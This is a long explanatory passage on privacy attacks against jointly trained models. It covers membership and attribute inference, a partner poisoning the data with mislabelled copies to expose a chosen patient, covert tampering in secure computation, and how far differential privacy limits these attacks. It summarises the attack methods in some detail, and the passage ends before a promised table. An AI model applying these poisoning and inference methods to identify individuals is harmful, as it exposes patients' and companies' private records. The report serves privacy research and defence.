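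That attack, however, uses each party's model separately, which a server can do and a participant in a large partnership cannot. In a further test, the attacker had only the combined model of a group of parties, which is closer to what a participant sees. The share of members caught by the same attack fell from 12% to 1.5%, and the share caught by another attack fell from 11% to zero. A much simpler attack, which follows a record's loss from round to round, still caught 13%. So a participant can learn something from the sequence of models, but the strongest published results usually come from attacks by the server. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a curious server as the predominant assumption in research on jointly trained language models.

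A can also measure how well each intermediate model fits the patient's record. Ten independent measurements would widen the gap between members and non-members by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, relative to the random variation. But each model starts from the previous one, so the measurements share most of their random variation and the gain is smaller.

There is not yet a theory of how much less A can learn when the intermediate models are hidden. The standard analysis of differentially private training assumes that the attacker sees all of them. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) reports that hiding them provably improves protection in some cases, but that whether it does so for models like neural networks was an open problem. Secure multiparty computation can hide every intermediate model, so that A can only choose its own records and examine the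 finished model.

### Turning one record into the deciding vote

A needs a model that behaves as differently as possible depending on whether B submitted the patient's record. Tramèr and colleagues showed how an attacker can achieve this by poisoning the training data. Submitting several copies of the record to make the model memorize it would backfire, because the model would then fit the record well whether or not B had submitted it too.

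The idea is clearest for a nearest-neighbour classifier. This kind of model stores all the training records, finds the three that are most similar to a new patient, and predicts the outcome that most of them had. Suppose A wants to know whether B submitted a certain patient, who was readmitted. A submits three records:

- an exact copy of the patient's record, marked "readmitted"
- an exact copy marked "not readmitted"
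- a very slightly altered copy, also marked "not readmitted"

A then asks the finished model about the patient. If B submitted the real record, the three closest matches are that record and A's two exact copies. Two of the three are labeled "readmitted", so the model predicts readmission. If B did not submit it, the three closest matches are all A's, and two of them are labeled "not readmitted". A can therefore tell with certainty whether B submitted the record, as long as no other record is closer to the patient's than the altered copy. Tramèr and colleagues prove that for some records, an attacker that does not poison the data could do no better than guess.

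A similar trick works on a neural network, even though it does not count votes. The attacker submits copies of the record with the same wrong label, and the model learns to give the record that label. If the other party's data contains the correctly labelled record, it contradicts what the model learned from the copies and changes the model much more than it would have without them. One example is the picture of a ship that models recognized with almost 100% confidence whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies in the data, models that had also trained on the correctly labelled picture gave the correct label a confidence between 0.4% and 28.5%, compared with at most 2.4% for models that had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore reveals that the other party's data contains the picture.

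Tramèr and colleagues tested poisoning on 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio test caught 7% of members without poisoning and 59% with eight mislabelled copies per picture, or about 0.03% of the training data. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, poisoning raises the probability that a flagged record is a member from 41% to 86%. The test caught half of the members at a false-positive rate of 24% without poisoning and 0.05% with it.

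Poisoning most reduces the privacy of the people who were safest without it. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members identified from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning made little difference for the 5% that were easiest to identify. Patients with ordinary records are normally hard to identify, but A can use poisoning to remove that protection from any patient it chooses.

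Adding mislabelled copies of a picture also reduces the computation the attack needs. After 16 copies, the model's confidence levels on different pictures become so similar that one cutoff works for all of them. With this single cutoff and no shadow models, the attack identified 43% of members.

Poisoning can also expose unknown attributes of a record. The attacker submits mislabelled copies of every possible version of the record, for example one set with "male" and one with "female". The model then has a high error on every version, but the error is lower on the true version if that record is in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used a model that predicts income from census data and tried to infer the gender of 500 people whose records were in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an earlier attack identified 1% of the women, while theirs identified 30% using 16 false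 records per person. Some of this gain may come from the shadow models they added at the same time.

Without poisoning, the earlier attack did worse than imputation, which guesses gender from general patterns, so access to the joint model seemed to reveal nothing extra about these people. With four or more false records per person, the attack did better than imputation. A partnership that tests its model only with honest data could therefore conclude that the model leaks nothing about individuals, even if a partner's false records have already made it leak.

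All of this requires A to know in advance whose records it wants to test. If A supplies half of the data, it can also make all of B's records easier to identify. In the test with two parties of 12,500 pictures each, the attacker gave all of its own pictures the same label. This raised the share of the other party's pictures that it identified from 9% to 16% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and lowered the false-positive rate at which it identified half of them from 24% to 3%. The gain is much smaller than with the targeted attack, and the attacker has to ruin its whole contribution to get it.

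### Would a partner cheat?

Zhang and colleagues expect partners to stay honest because the partners need a good model and fear being caught. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), most federated systems in use assume that everyone follows the procedure. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a new protocol that makes the same assumption.

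The need for a good model deters a hospital from mislabelling half of its patients, but it hardly deters one that is curious about a single patient and needs only eight false records in a training set of 25,000. Tramèr and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 92% to 88%, which they call minimal. A hospital would care about that drop, because it means 50% more errors, but they were attacking 250 pictures at once, with up to 4,000 false records. The loss of accuracy grows with the number of people the attacker wants to test, so the need for a good model protects patients in general better than it protects an individual target, such as a politician, a colleague or a former spouse.

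A participant's risk of being caught submitting false records depends on who can inspect them. Under secure multiparty computation, no party sees the others' records, so none can notice eight near-identical patients with implausible outcomes. An auditor with access to A's data probably could, since Tramèr and colleagues did not try to disguise the false records. How well the attack would work with disguised records is unknown. A few wrong labels would not prove bad intent, because real hospital records also contain coding errors.

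In federated learning, the server can compare the parties' updates and discard unusual ones. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, tested whether such filters stop a participant that makes its harmful updates resemble honest ones. On the Texas hospital data, an attacker that only watched correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 59% of the time, and one that poisoned the training did so 84% of the time. Two established filters reduced the poisoning attacker's accuracy only to 82% or 83%, while a new filter, which compares the overall direction of the updates, reduced it to 76%. These figures are for an attacker that cannot see the honest parties' updates. A poisoning attacker that could see them was right 90% of the time without a filter and 80% with the new one.

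These accuracies somewhat overstate how well a real attacker would do, because Mo and colleagues took them from the round in which the attack worked best, and a real attacker would not know which round that was. They also found that a single cheating party did worse as the number of parties rose from 8 to 30. Still, the filters offer less protection than partners might hope. They require access to each party's separate update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. With only two hospitals, there is no majority to compare a suspicious update against. A filter may also wrongly flag a children's hospital among general hospitals because its updates differ from theirs.

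A hospital that helps run a secure computation has another way to cheat. Many secure training protocols guarantee privacy only if every party carries out its steps correctly, which designers accept because such protocols are more efficient. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) found that a party can tamper with the training in several of these protocols with essentially no risk of detection, and can make the model leak other parties' records. They therefore reject the argument, made by some, that an established company would not risk its reputation by tampering. They simulated the effects on ordinary training instead of attacking a working system, and they mostly considered outside servers that do the computation for the data owners. Hospitals that run the computation themselves would be in the same position as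 those servers.

The argument from incentives works best where cheating hurts the cheater and is easy to detect, and neither is true of the targeted attacks. Partners may still have good reasons to trust each other, such as contracts, professional duties or a long history together, but they cannot infer from a well-performing model that nobody cheated.

### What each protection covers

Partners can check the training data, the training itself, or its output. Checking one does little to check the other two.

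Input checks flag duplicates, impossible values and outcomes that do not fit the rest of a record. They can catch crude poisoning, and they make a disguised attack harder, but they do not stop a participant that submits true records and only studies the model. They may also remove the records of unusual but genuine patients, who are the reason the hospitals are training together.

An actively secure protocol prevents or detects tampering by parties that break the rules, but it requires more computation and communication. It would stop the attacks that Jagielski and colleagues describe, but not the poisoning attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, in which the attacker follows every step of the protocol. Such a protocol is only guaranteed to be as safe as a trusted third party, and A could give false records to a trusted third party too. Melis and colleagues make the same point about the term "honest-but-curious",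 which in cryptography restricts the messages a party sends but not the data it chooses to submit.

The limit that differential privacy sets holds for every possible dataset, including a poisoned one. Applied to membership inference, the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate

With an epsilon of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members, however many false records A submits. With an epsilon of 8, exp(ε) is almost 3,000, and the formula doesn't rule out an attack that identifies every member. If A can see the intermediate models, the guarantee has to cover all of them together.

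A less demanding alternative is to cap the loss that any single record can contribute during training. Tramèr and colleagues found that a moderate cap greatly weakened the targeted attack but barely affected ordinary membership inference, and had no effect on the attacker that mislabelled half of the data. A much stricter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the number of members identified.

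To hide facts about a whole hospital, such as when it began to treat a certain disease, the parties need the stronger version of differential privacy, which covers each party's entire contribution. This version takes far more noise when there are few parties. Melis and colleagues tried it with up to 30, and the training never produced a usable model. Neither version keeps the model accurate if a partner submits false data. Both also assume that the parties add the agreed noise, so if a party might tamper with the computation, differential privacy also requires an actively secure protocol.

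## How well do these attacks work on realistic joint models?

Many of the tests used data that no partnership would train on, such as small photographs of ships and birds. Researchers have also tried the attacks on chemical libraries, genomes and text. The results range from no better than guessing to almost perfect, largely because some attackers had only the finished model and others ran the server. Zheng and Li, in *CMI*, argue that most attacks on federated learning either make impractical assumptions or do not generalize well, so they may be a poor measure of the risk.

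### Ten drug companies

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a three-year European project in which ten drug companies trained joint models. The models predict how a compound will behave in laboratory tests, for example whether it is toxic. The companies contributed data on about 20 million compounds, most of them not yet patented. A company that found out which compounds a rival had tested could guess what drugs the rival was working on.

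The companies trained the first part of each model, the trunk, together. It turned a compound's structure into a list of numbers. Each company had its own second part, the head, which turned those numbers into predictions for that company's tests. The companies normally kept these heads private, so a participant could not check how well the model predicted a rival's results. That ruled out the simplest attacks, which look for low errors.

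*Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022) studied the risks of such a project using public data. It divided about 265,000 records from ChEMBL, a database of compounds, among ten simulated companies, which held from 256 to 68,359 records each.

In one attack, a participant with only the final trunk runs compounds through it, some from the training data (members) and some not, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by the trunk's output. The classifier was right for 62% of the compounds it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 68% of members but, judging from its precision, also flagged about 44% of non-members. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, a flag would raise the probability of membership from 1% to only about 1.5%.

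A participant that sees the sum of all the companies' updates in every round can use another attack. A compound enters the model as a list of 32,000 zeros and ones that record which chemical fragments it contains, and on average fewer than 70 of them are ones. As with the words and places in Melis and colleagues' attack, a batch changes only the parameters for the fragments in its compounds. The attacker flags a compound if, for each of its fragments, more than half of the corresponding parameters have changed.

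This attack was 82% accurate at identifying whether a compound was in the current batch. It flagged every compound that was in the batch, but also about 35% of those that were not. The attacker needs no training data and doesn't need to know the compound's test results.

Pejo and colleagues calculate a 93% chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds. This overstates the risk because it treats an attack's accuracy as its probability of success. By the same calculation, replacing both attacks with coin tosses would still give a 75% chance of at least one success.

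With ten companies, neither attack shows which company a compound belongs to unless a company leaves during training. In a simulation, ten companies trained together for 30 passes through the data, then one left and the others continued for 30 more. The attacker kept testing for a compound that only the departing company had, and detected it in 26 of the first 30 passes and in none of the last 30. The probability of such a split by chance is about 4 in 10 trillion, so the attacker could be confident that the compound belonged to the company that left. A company that joins late is exposed in the same way.

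The compound in this example was probably easier to trace than most. An average compound, with a false-positive rate of 35% per batch, would have caused false alarms after the company left. A compound with rare fragments would cause few false alarms, and a company may especially want to keep such a compound secret.

On the real platform, secure aggregation hid each company's updates, and every company had to take part in every round. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest allowing companies to join or leave only in groups. They cite an accuracy above 90% for an attacker that sees a single company's update, but consider the remaining risks acceptable with these protections.

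The real companies also sent only some of their parameter changes in each round, chosen at random and the same for every company. When Pejo and colleagues tried sending 20% to 60% of the changes, the attack on the updates did no better than guessing. This may be partly because their attack requires more than half of a fragment's parameters to change, which is impossible if the companies send only 20% or 40% of them. A real participant would know which parameters the companies had selected and could ignore the rest.

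### Molecules in a published model

A drug company may also publish a model or let outsiders query it. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could learn from queries alone. Each model had a single owner, but a participant in joint training would have at least as much access as this attacker.

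The study used the likelihood-ratio attack and a newer relative, the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which also compares a record with other records. One model predicted whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. Its training data contained 859 molecules, and the attacker had a similar number of non-members for comparison. The likelihood-ratio attack identified 23 of the 859 without flagging any non-members, while guessing would have identified about two. When the attacker accepted ten false positives, the attack identified 100. Combining the two attacks raised the number found without false positives from 23 to 53, because they often found different molecules.

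A test with no false positives can still wrongly flag new molecules. The attacker set the cutoff just above the highest score among roughly 860 non-members, so about one new non-member in 860 would exceed it. At that rate, a member is about 23 times as likely to be flagged as a non-member. If 1% of candidates were members, a flagged molecule would have about a 19% chance of being one. A rival that already suspected a particular molecule could be much more confident after seeing it flagged.

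The molecules at greatest risk were often the most valuable. In the case above, 21 of the 23 belonged to the rarer class, which cannot reach the brain. In two larger datasets, the rarer class was the molecules with the effect the researchers were looking for, and some attacks identified these at up to 20 times the rate for all molecules. Molecules unlike the rest of the training data also tended to be easier to identify.

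Leakage also depended on the type of model, and was lowest for networks that represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. On the two largest datasets, with about 49,000 and 138,000 training molecules, neither attack did better than guessing against these networks. They were also among the most accurate models.

In all these tests, the attacker's molecules came from the same dataset as the target's. Krüger and colleagues warn that the attacks may work less well on a company's private library, which can contain chemistry missing from public data. A participant in a joint project may have more suitable data than an outsider, but its library may also differ from its rivals'.

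### A contest on soybean genomes

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) invited the public to attack models trained on genetic data, to test how well differential privacy protects the parties if they cannot trust the central server. One set of models predicted the colour of soybean seeds.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that did best overall in the membership contest. The data covered 125,767 gene variants, but each party had few plants. Four parties each trained a model, and the attacker was the server, working with one of them. The attacker could query every party's own model, which a participant normally cannot do.

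The attacker had to decide which of the four parties, if any, had used each of 73 plants. It worked as follows:

1. For each party, it trained seven classifiers to distinguish possible members from known non-members by the model's predictions. Many of the possible members were not real ones. For the colluding party, only 13 of 23 were.
2. It combined the seven scores with the model's loss on the plant, and trained a final classifier on the colluding party's data, where it knew the true answers.
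3. It adjusted this classifier to each of the other parties using plants known not to be in that party's data.
4. It assigned each plant to the party with the highest score, or to none if no score stood out.

The table shows the results without differential privacy and with two values of epsilon. Random assignment would get about 26% of the plants right. The middle columns show how many members each method found with at most one false positive in a separate test on the colluding party's model. That test had 13 members and 103 non-members.

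| Epsilon | Plants assigned correctly | Members found, combined attack | Members found, loss only | Model accuracy in more realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | About 93% |
| 200 | 38% | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 80–85% |
| 10 | 25% | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 16–47% |

With only 73 plants, each percentage in the second column has a margin of error of about 10 or 11 points. The fall from 53% to 25% is too large to plausibly be chance, but either of its two steps alone could be. The share of members found is even less precise, since a single plant changes it by almost 8 percentage points.

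The contest also made the attack easier than usual. Each party trained for 100 passes through its own small dataset, so the models fitted their training records very closely. For the last column, Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of federated learning with 1, 5 or 20 passes per round. At an epsilon of 10, the model did little better than guessing among the four colours, which would be right about 25% of the time. Bertoli measured how accurate these more realistic models were, but not how much they leaked.

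The organizers' own account, NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), is less favourable to differential privacy. It reports that models resisted the most successful membership attacks about equally well with an epsilon of 10, an epsilon of 200 and no differential privacy. The best attack on the most vulnerable party's model had a success rate of 80%. As the organizers lowered epsilon, the models became useless for prediction before they became private, and some still leaked membership well beyond that point.

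This is hard to reconcile with Bertoli's table, where none of the eight attacks assigned more than 28% of plants correctly at an epsilon of 10. The difference may come from the scoring. Deciding whether a plant was in one party's data is easier than deciding which of four parties, if any, held it, and some parties' models were more vulnerable than others. The formal guarantee is compatible with either result because it hardly limits an attack at an epsilon of 10.

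Another task in the contest, which used genetic data from dogs, was to guess from an update whether a party had trained on data from a hound. The guesses were right about half the time, no better than chance. So the same kind of data can leak in one test and not in another.

The contest also showed that an attacker does not need much expertise. One contestant used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to create a highly successful attack.

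### Language models

Attacks on large language models have produced some of the weakest results and some of the strongest. The weak results mostly concern pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and processes most passages only once or twice.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied the likelihood-ratio attack, with many reference models, to language models trained for one pass over their text. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. Training for more than one pass could make the attack more successful.

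*CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several attacks on Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None had an AUC significantly better than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one attack on the smallest model found 2.5 times as many members as guessing would, but this advantage shrank on larger models. These results are averages over a broad collection, so some passages could still be much more exposed.

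These results are weak evidence about hospitals that fine-tune a public model on their clinical notes, because fine-tuning uses much less text than pretraining and often repeats it. Chen and colleagues' attack on fine-tuned models did much better than the attacks on Pythia, and a participant with the finished joint model could run it without having watched the training.

An attacker that sees the updates can do much better. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* presents an attack called ProjRes, in which a curious server examines one party's update from a single batch of 16 texts. The main tests had 30 parties. ProjRes was almost always right, even on models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. On those models, several older attacks had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.58, so most were little better than guessing.

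ProjRes exploits the way parties usually fine-tune a large model, which is to train small additional layers and leave most of the model's parameters unchanged. Each text reaches such a layer as a long list of numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter model), and the layer's update consists of weighted sums of the lists in the batch. The attacker calculates the list for a candidate text and checks whether those sums can be combined to reproduce it. If the match is almost exact, the text was in the batch.

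A text from outside the batch is very unlikely to fit by accident, because the weighted sums of sixteen lists of 4,096 numbers cover only a tiny part of the possible space. For comparison, lists of three numbers are points in ordinary space. The weighted sums of two such lists fill only a plane, and an unrelated third list would almost never lie exactly in it.

A participant usually sees only the sum of its partners' updates. In principle, the same check would work on the sum if the partners' batches together contained far fewer lists than the layer has dimensions. For example, 29 partners with 16 texts each would contribute 464 lists. The check would fail if the parties trained on so many texts between updates that their lists filled the whole space. Secure aggregation would therefore not necessarily prevent this attack, but it would hide which partner had the text.

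The finished model can also retain passages from the training data. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models trained with federated learning memorize text across parties, though less than within one party's data. It argues that earlier studies probably underestimated memorization because they planted unusual phrases in the training data and looked for exact copies. Extracting such passages is closer to reconstruction than to membership inference, and it shows that combining many parties' updates does not erase individual texts.

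### What makes an attack easier

A dataset is easier to attack when it has few records and many attributes. For a list of averages, the gap between members and non-members is √(d/n) standard deviations, where d is the number of attributes and n is the number of records. That gap is about 35 for 100 plants with 125,767 gene variants, and about 0.04 for MELLODDY's 20 million compounds with 32,000 chemical fragments. These figures are only a rough guide, because a neural network is not a list of averages and neighbouring gene variants are not independent. But Krüger and colleagues also identified a smaller share of the training molecules when the dataset was larger.

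Having more data does not protect a party whose updates the attacker can see separately. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of photographs per party, their server attack remained effective, and it became more effective on one type of network.

Repeated training on the same records also increases the risk. In federated learning, training longer between updates hides individual batches, but it makes each party's model fit that party's records more closely. Zhu and colleagues' attack became more successful when each party made more passes through its data before sending an update.

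Larger batches weaken the attack on chemical fragments, as they weakened Melis and colleagues' attack on places. Pejo and colleagues also weakened their attack by randomly ignoring part of each compound's list of fragments during training. Ignoring 20% made little difference, but ignoring 60% or more considerably reduced the attack's accuracy.

Adding parties generally makes a participant's attack harder, but not necessarily a server's. In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the server compares one party's update with the others' to learn what an update looks like without the record being tested. As the number of parties grew from 5 to 30, the server had more updates to compare and tended to identify more members. Partners therefore can't judge the risk from a server by how well a participant's attack works, or the reverse.

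Differences between the parties' data can also make the server's attack easier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Zhu and colleagues identified 67% of members when every party had a similar mix of photographs, and 98% when the mixes were very different. Part of this increase comes from the classes rather than from individual records, because if only one party has pictures of a certain class, the class alone is a strong clue to where a picture came from. Similarly, a patient's age would be a strong clue if one hospital treated children and the others treated adults.

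Unusual records, such as those for a patient with a rare disease or for a new kind of molecule, are again at greater risk in most of these settings.

### Has a real partner done this?

None of these studies reports a real partner using a joint model to infer another partner's records. The attackers were researchers and contestants working with public data or simulated partnerships.

This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A participant can run the attack on its own computers, where nobody else would notice. If a drug company learned that a rival was testing a certain compound, it could change its own research plans without telling anyone how it knew. The rival might never suspect the joint model, since the information could also have come from a patent application, a conference or a former employee.

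There may also have been few opportunities for attacks so far. NIST's organizers had not found anyone who had used federated learning on genetic data to learn something that changed medical practice. Competitors did train joint models on valuable data in MELLODDY, but they had agreed on rules, hired an outside firm to audit the platform's security, and required at least three companies to review any later change to the code. Those checks make tampering harder, but they would not reveal a company that only studied the finished trunk.

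## What can the parties do before they release the model?

A partner can study the finished model without breaking any rules or leaving a trace, so the other parties have to limit what the model reveals before that partner receives it.

Secure multiparty computation and secure aggregation protect the training but not its result. Wang, Liu and colleagues show in *SIGuard* that the finished model can leak information about its training data even if the parties keep it encrypted and only let people query it. They attacked four such systems. The systems approximate some steps of the calculation, so their predictions differ slightly from those of an ordinary model, but these small errors did not hide the traces of individual records. On a dataset of places people had visited, one attack correctly classified up to 99% of records as members or non-members of the training data.

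To limit what the finished model reveals, the parties can use differential privacy, which comes with a guarantee, or one of several measures that come without one.

### The guarantee and what it allows

Most training programs use a version of differential privacy with a second number, delta (δ). A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

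Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Delta allows for a small chance that the limit set by epsilon fails. It must be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A program that published one of its 10,000 records at random would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.01%, even though it would expose someone's record every time it ran.

The limit on membership inference, now with delta, follows directly. Let S be all the models for which an attacker would answer "member". If D contains the patient's record, the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate. If D′ does not contain it, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So

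true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate + δ

The same argument for the answer "not a member" gives a second limit:

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − exp(−ε) × (1 − δ − false-positive rate)

The stricter of the two applies. The middle column of the table shows it for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a delta of 0.001%.

| Epsilon | Members an attack can find, from epsilon and delta alone | Members an attack can find, if the method adds normal noise once |
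|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 15% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 14% |

At an epsilon of 10, the general limit rules out almost nothing. The attacks on the soybean models failed in Bertoli's tests, but a different attack on a model with this epsilon could still succeed.

The parties can often prove more if they know exactly how the noise was added. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, replace epsilon with a whole curve, which gives the best possible true-positive rate for every false-positive rate. For normally distributed noise added once, the curve has the same form as the formula for a list of averages:

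true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

Here μ is the largest change that one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. An epsilon of 10 with a delta of 0.001% corresponds to a μ of 2, which gives the 14% in the table. This guarantee is weak, because if one candidate in a hundred is a member, a flagged record could have a 58% chance of being a member.

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, found a "huge gap" between the leakage that differential privacy allowed and the leakage they could measure. Every model accurate enough to be useful had a practically meaningless guarantee, but the attacks still revealed fairly little. Such a gap may come partly from loose calculations, which a curve can tighten, and partly from weak attacks, which other researchers can improve.

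### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is called DP-SGD. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, describe it as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how each parameter should change to reduce the error on that record.
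3. It clips the gradient. If the list's length, in the geometric sense, is more than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks the whole list to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ × C.
5. It divides the result by the batch size, updates the model and starts again.

Clipping keeps any one patient from moving the sum by more than C, and the noise hides changes of that size. Every step reveals a little more, so the program has to add up the privacy loss over the whole training. The random batches reduce that loss because an attacker does not know which steps used a given record.

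In federated learning, the parties also have to decide who adds the noise. If the server does, they have to trust it with their exact updates. *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that each party clip its own update and add noise before sending it.

Each participant knows the noise it added. If hospitals A and B each add half of the required variance, A can subtract its own noise from the total, leaving only B's half to protect B's patients. Each party therefore has to add the full required variance itself. With ten parties, the total then has ten times the required variance, or about 3.2 times the required standard deviation. The parties can avoid this excess by generating the noise inside a secure computation, so that nobody knows any part of it.

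### Tighter limits on guessing a value

Kulynych and colleagues show that the curve for membership inference also limits attribute inference by an attacker that knows every other record in the training data. The attacker's share of correct guesses can be no higher than the true-positive rate that the curve allows when the false-positive rate equals the share the attacker could guess correctly without the model.

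Suppose A could guess a patient's genetic variant correctly 10% of the time without the model. With an epsilon of 3 and a delta of 0.001%, the general formula caps A's accuracy with the model at 95.5%. For normally distributed noise added once, the curve lowers this cap to 29%.

Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the state-level figures from the 2020 US census, which have an epsilon of 10.6. It lowered the upper bound on the gain in an attacker's accuracy from more than 99 percentage points, under a standard analysis, to 52. They also report that the largest possible gain is less than 0.001 points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. This is less reassuring than it seems, because someone who always guesses "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so even an attack that identified every patient would gain only 0.01 points.

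Cherubin and colleagues calculate a separate limit for each kind of attack on DP-SGD. For membership inference it is approximately

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ erf(p√T / (√2 σ))

where p is the share of records in each batch, T is the number of steps, and erf(x) is the share of a normal distribution within √2 × x standard deviations of its mean. With batches of 1% of the records, 2,000 steps and a σ of 3.5, the two rates can differ by at most about 10 percentage points.

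For attribute inference, the training program tries each possible value of the hidden attribute and measures how much the record's clipped gradient changes. If switching "diabetes" from yes to no never changes the gradient by more than a tenth of the theoretical maximum, the limit in the example falls from 10 points to about 1.

They tested this on census records, where the hidden attribute was age, and on shopping records, where it was one purchase. The table shows the upper limit on how often an attacker could choose correctly between two equally likely answers.

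| Data | Was the record in the training data? | What is the hidden value? |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 56% | 53% |
| Shopping | 57% | 51% |

So parties that worry only about hidden values could use less noise. For example, if everyone knows that B treats all the patients in a town, membership may not be a secret. But the limit depends on the training data, and Cherubin and colleagues warn that publishing it can reveal who was in the data. It also only weakly constrains the rare, confident guesses that matter most. For the census model, it still allows an attack that finds 7% of the people with a particular age at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

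Like the standard analysis, these limits assume an attacker that sees every intermediate update. Cherubin and colleagues tried but failed to prove a stricter limit for an attacker that sees only the finished model. Hospitals that use secure computation to hide the intermediate updates may therefore have more protection than they can prove.

### Whom the guarantee covers

The definition covers one record. If a patient had five stays at B and each stay is a separate record, an epsilon of 1 per record becomes 5 for the patient. For all 2,000 of B's records, epsilon becomes 2,000, which guarantees nothing about B as a whole.

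Protecting a whole party takes far more noise than protecting a single record. Suppose ten hospitals hold 20,000 records in total. One record counts for 1/20,000 of an average over all records, while one hospital counts for 1/10 of an average over hospitals. If the clipping limit is the same, protecting a hospital takes 2,000 times as much noise as protecting a record.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, has an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Its developers state that if the same sequence occurs twice, the guarantee treats the copies separately. Facts about one person may also be spread over many documents.

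The noise can still help where the guarantee is too weak to be useful. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of four small language models, up to 50 times each, then prompted the models with the text that preceded each one. With an epsilon of 5, none of the models produced the right address or number, even after 50 repetitions. But an epsilon of 5 per example is 250 for a phone number that occurs in 50 examples, so this result is again an observation and not something the guarantee ensures.

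Records can also depend on one another without belonging to the same person. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, point out that most tests draw members and non-members at random from the same pool, whereas in reality the members may all come from one hospital and the non-members from others. In the extreme case, all records within a hospital are identical, but they differ between hospitals. The model then reveals which hospital's data it was trained on, and therefore whether any given record was included. Each of the n training records adds to the evidence for this, so the factor exp(ε) grows to as much as exp(nε).

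Researchers trained models on heart patients from one of four sources (Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach) and used patients from the other three as non-members. Standard membership inference attacks were much more successful than when the patients were mixed across the sources before being split into members and non-members. In another test, the researchers removed sex from a set of census records and varied the share of men in the training data. An attack on a model trained only on women, using differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.01, was about as successful as an attack on a model trained without added noise on equal numbers of men and women.

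The attack detects the kind of person the model was trained on, and would give the same result for a similar person who was not in the data. Humphries and colleagues stress that this does not reveal a flaw in differential privacy. How much a participant learns depends on what it already knew. If A knows that B is a children's hospital, it learns little from finding that the model fits children well.

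The model also reveals general patterns at any epsilon that leaves it useful, so the noise does not prevent inferences about the smoker who never visited any of the hospitals.

### The cost in accuracy

Suppose a network has a million parameters, the batch has 256 records, and σ is 1. The sum of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 256 × C, which it reaches only if they all point in the same direction. The noise has a length of about √1,000,000 × C, or 1,000 × C, so in each step it is about four times as large as the largest possible signal. The noise partly cancels out over many steps, but it still makes training slower and less precise.

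Larger batches help because the signal grows with the number of records and the noise does not. VaultGemma's developers used batches of about 518,000 sequences, so the signal could be up to 27 times as large as the noise. A partnership of hospitals with a few thousand patients cannot use batches that large.

Recent medical models vary in how much accuracy they lose. *Fed-XLM-R* describes a federated model that sorts texts about mental health by urgency. *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis* tests its method on three kinds of images, including images of COVID-19 patients. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), two parties train a model on medical images. The table gives each model's accuracy. The last row shows how often VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, chose the right continuation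 of a short text.

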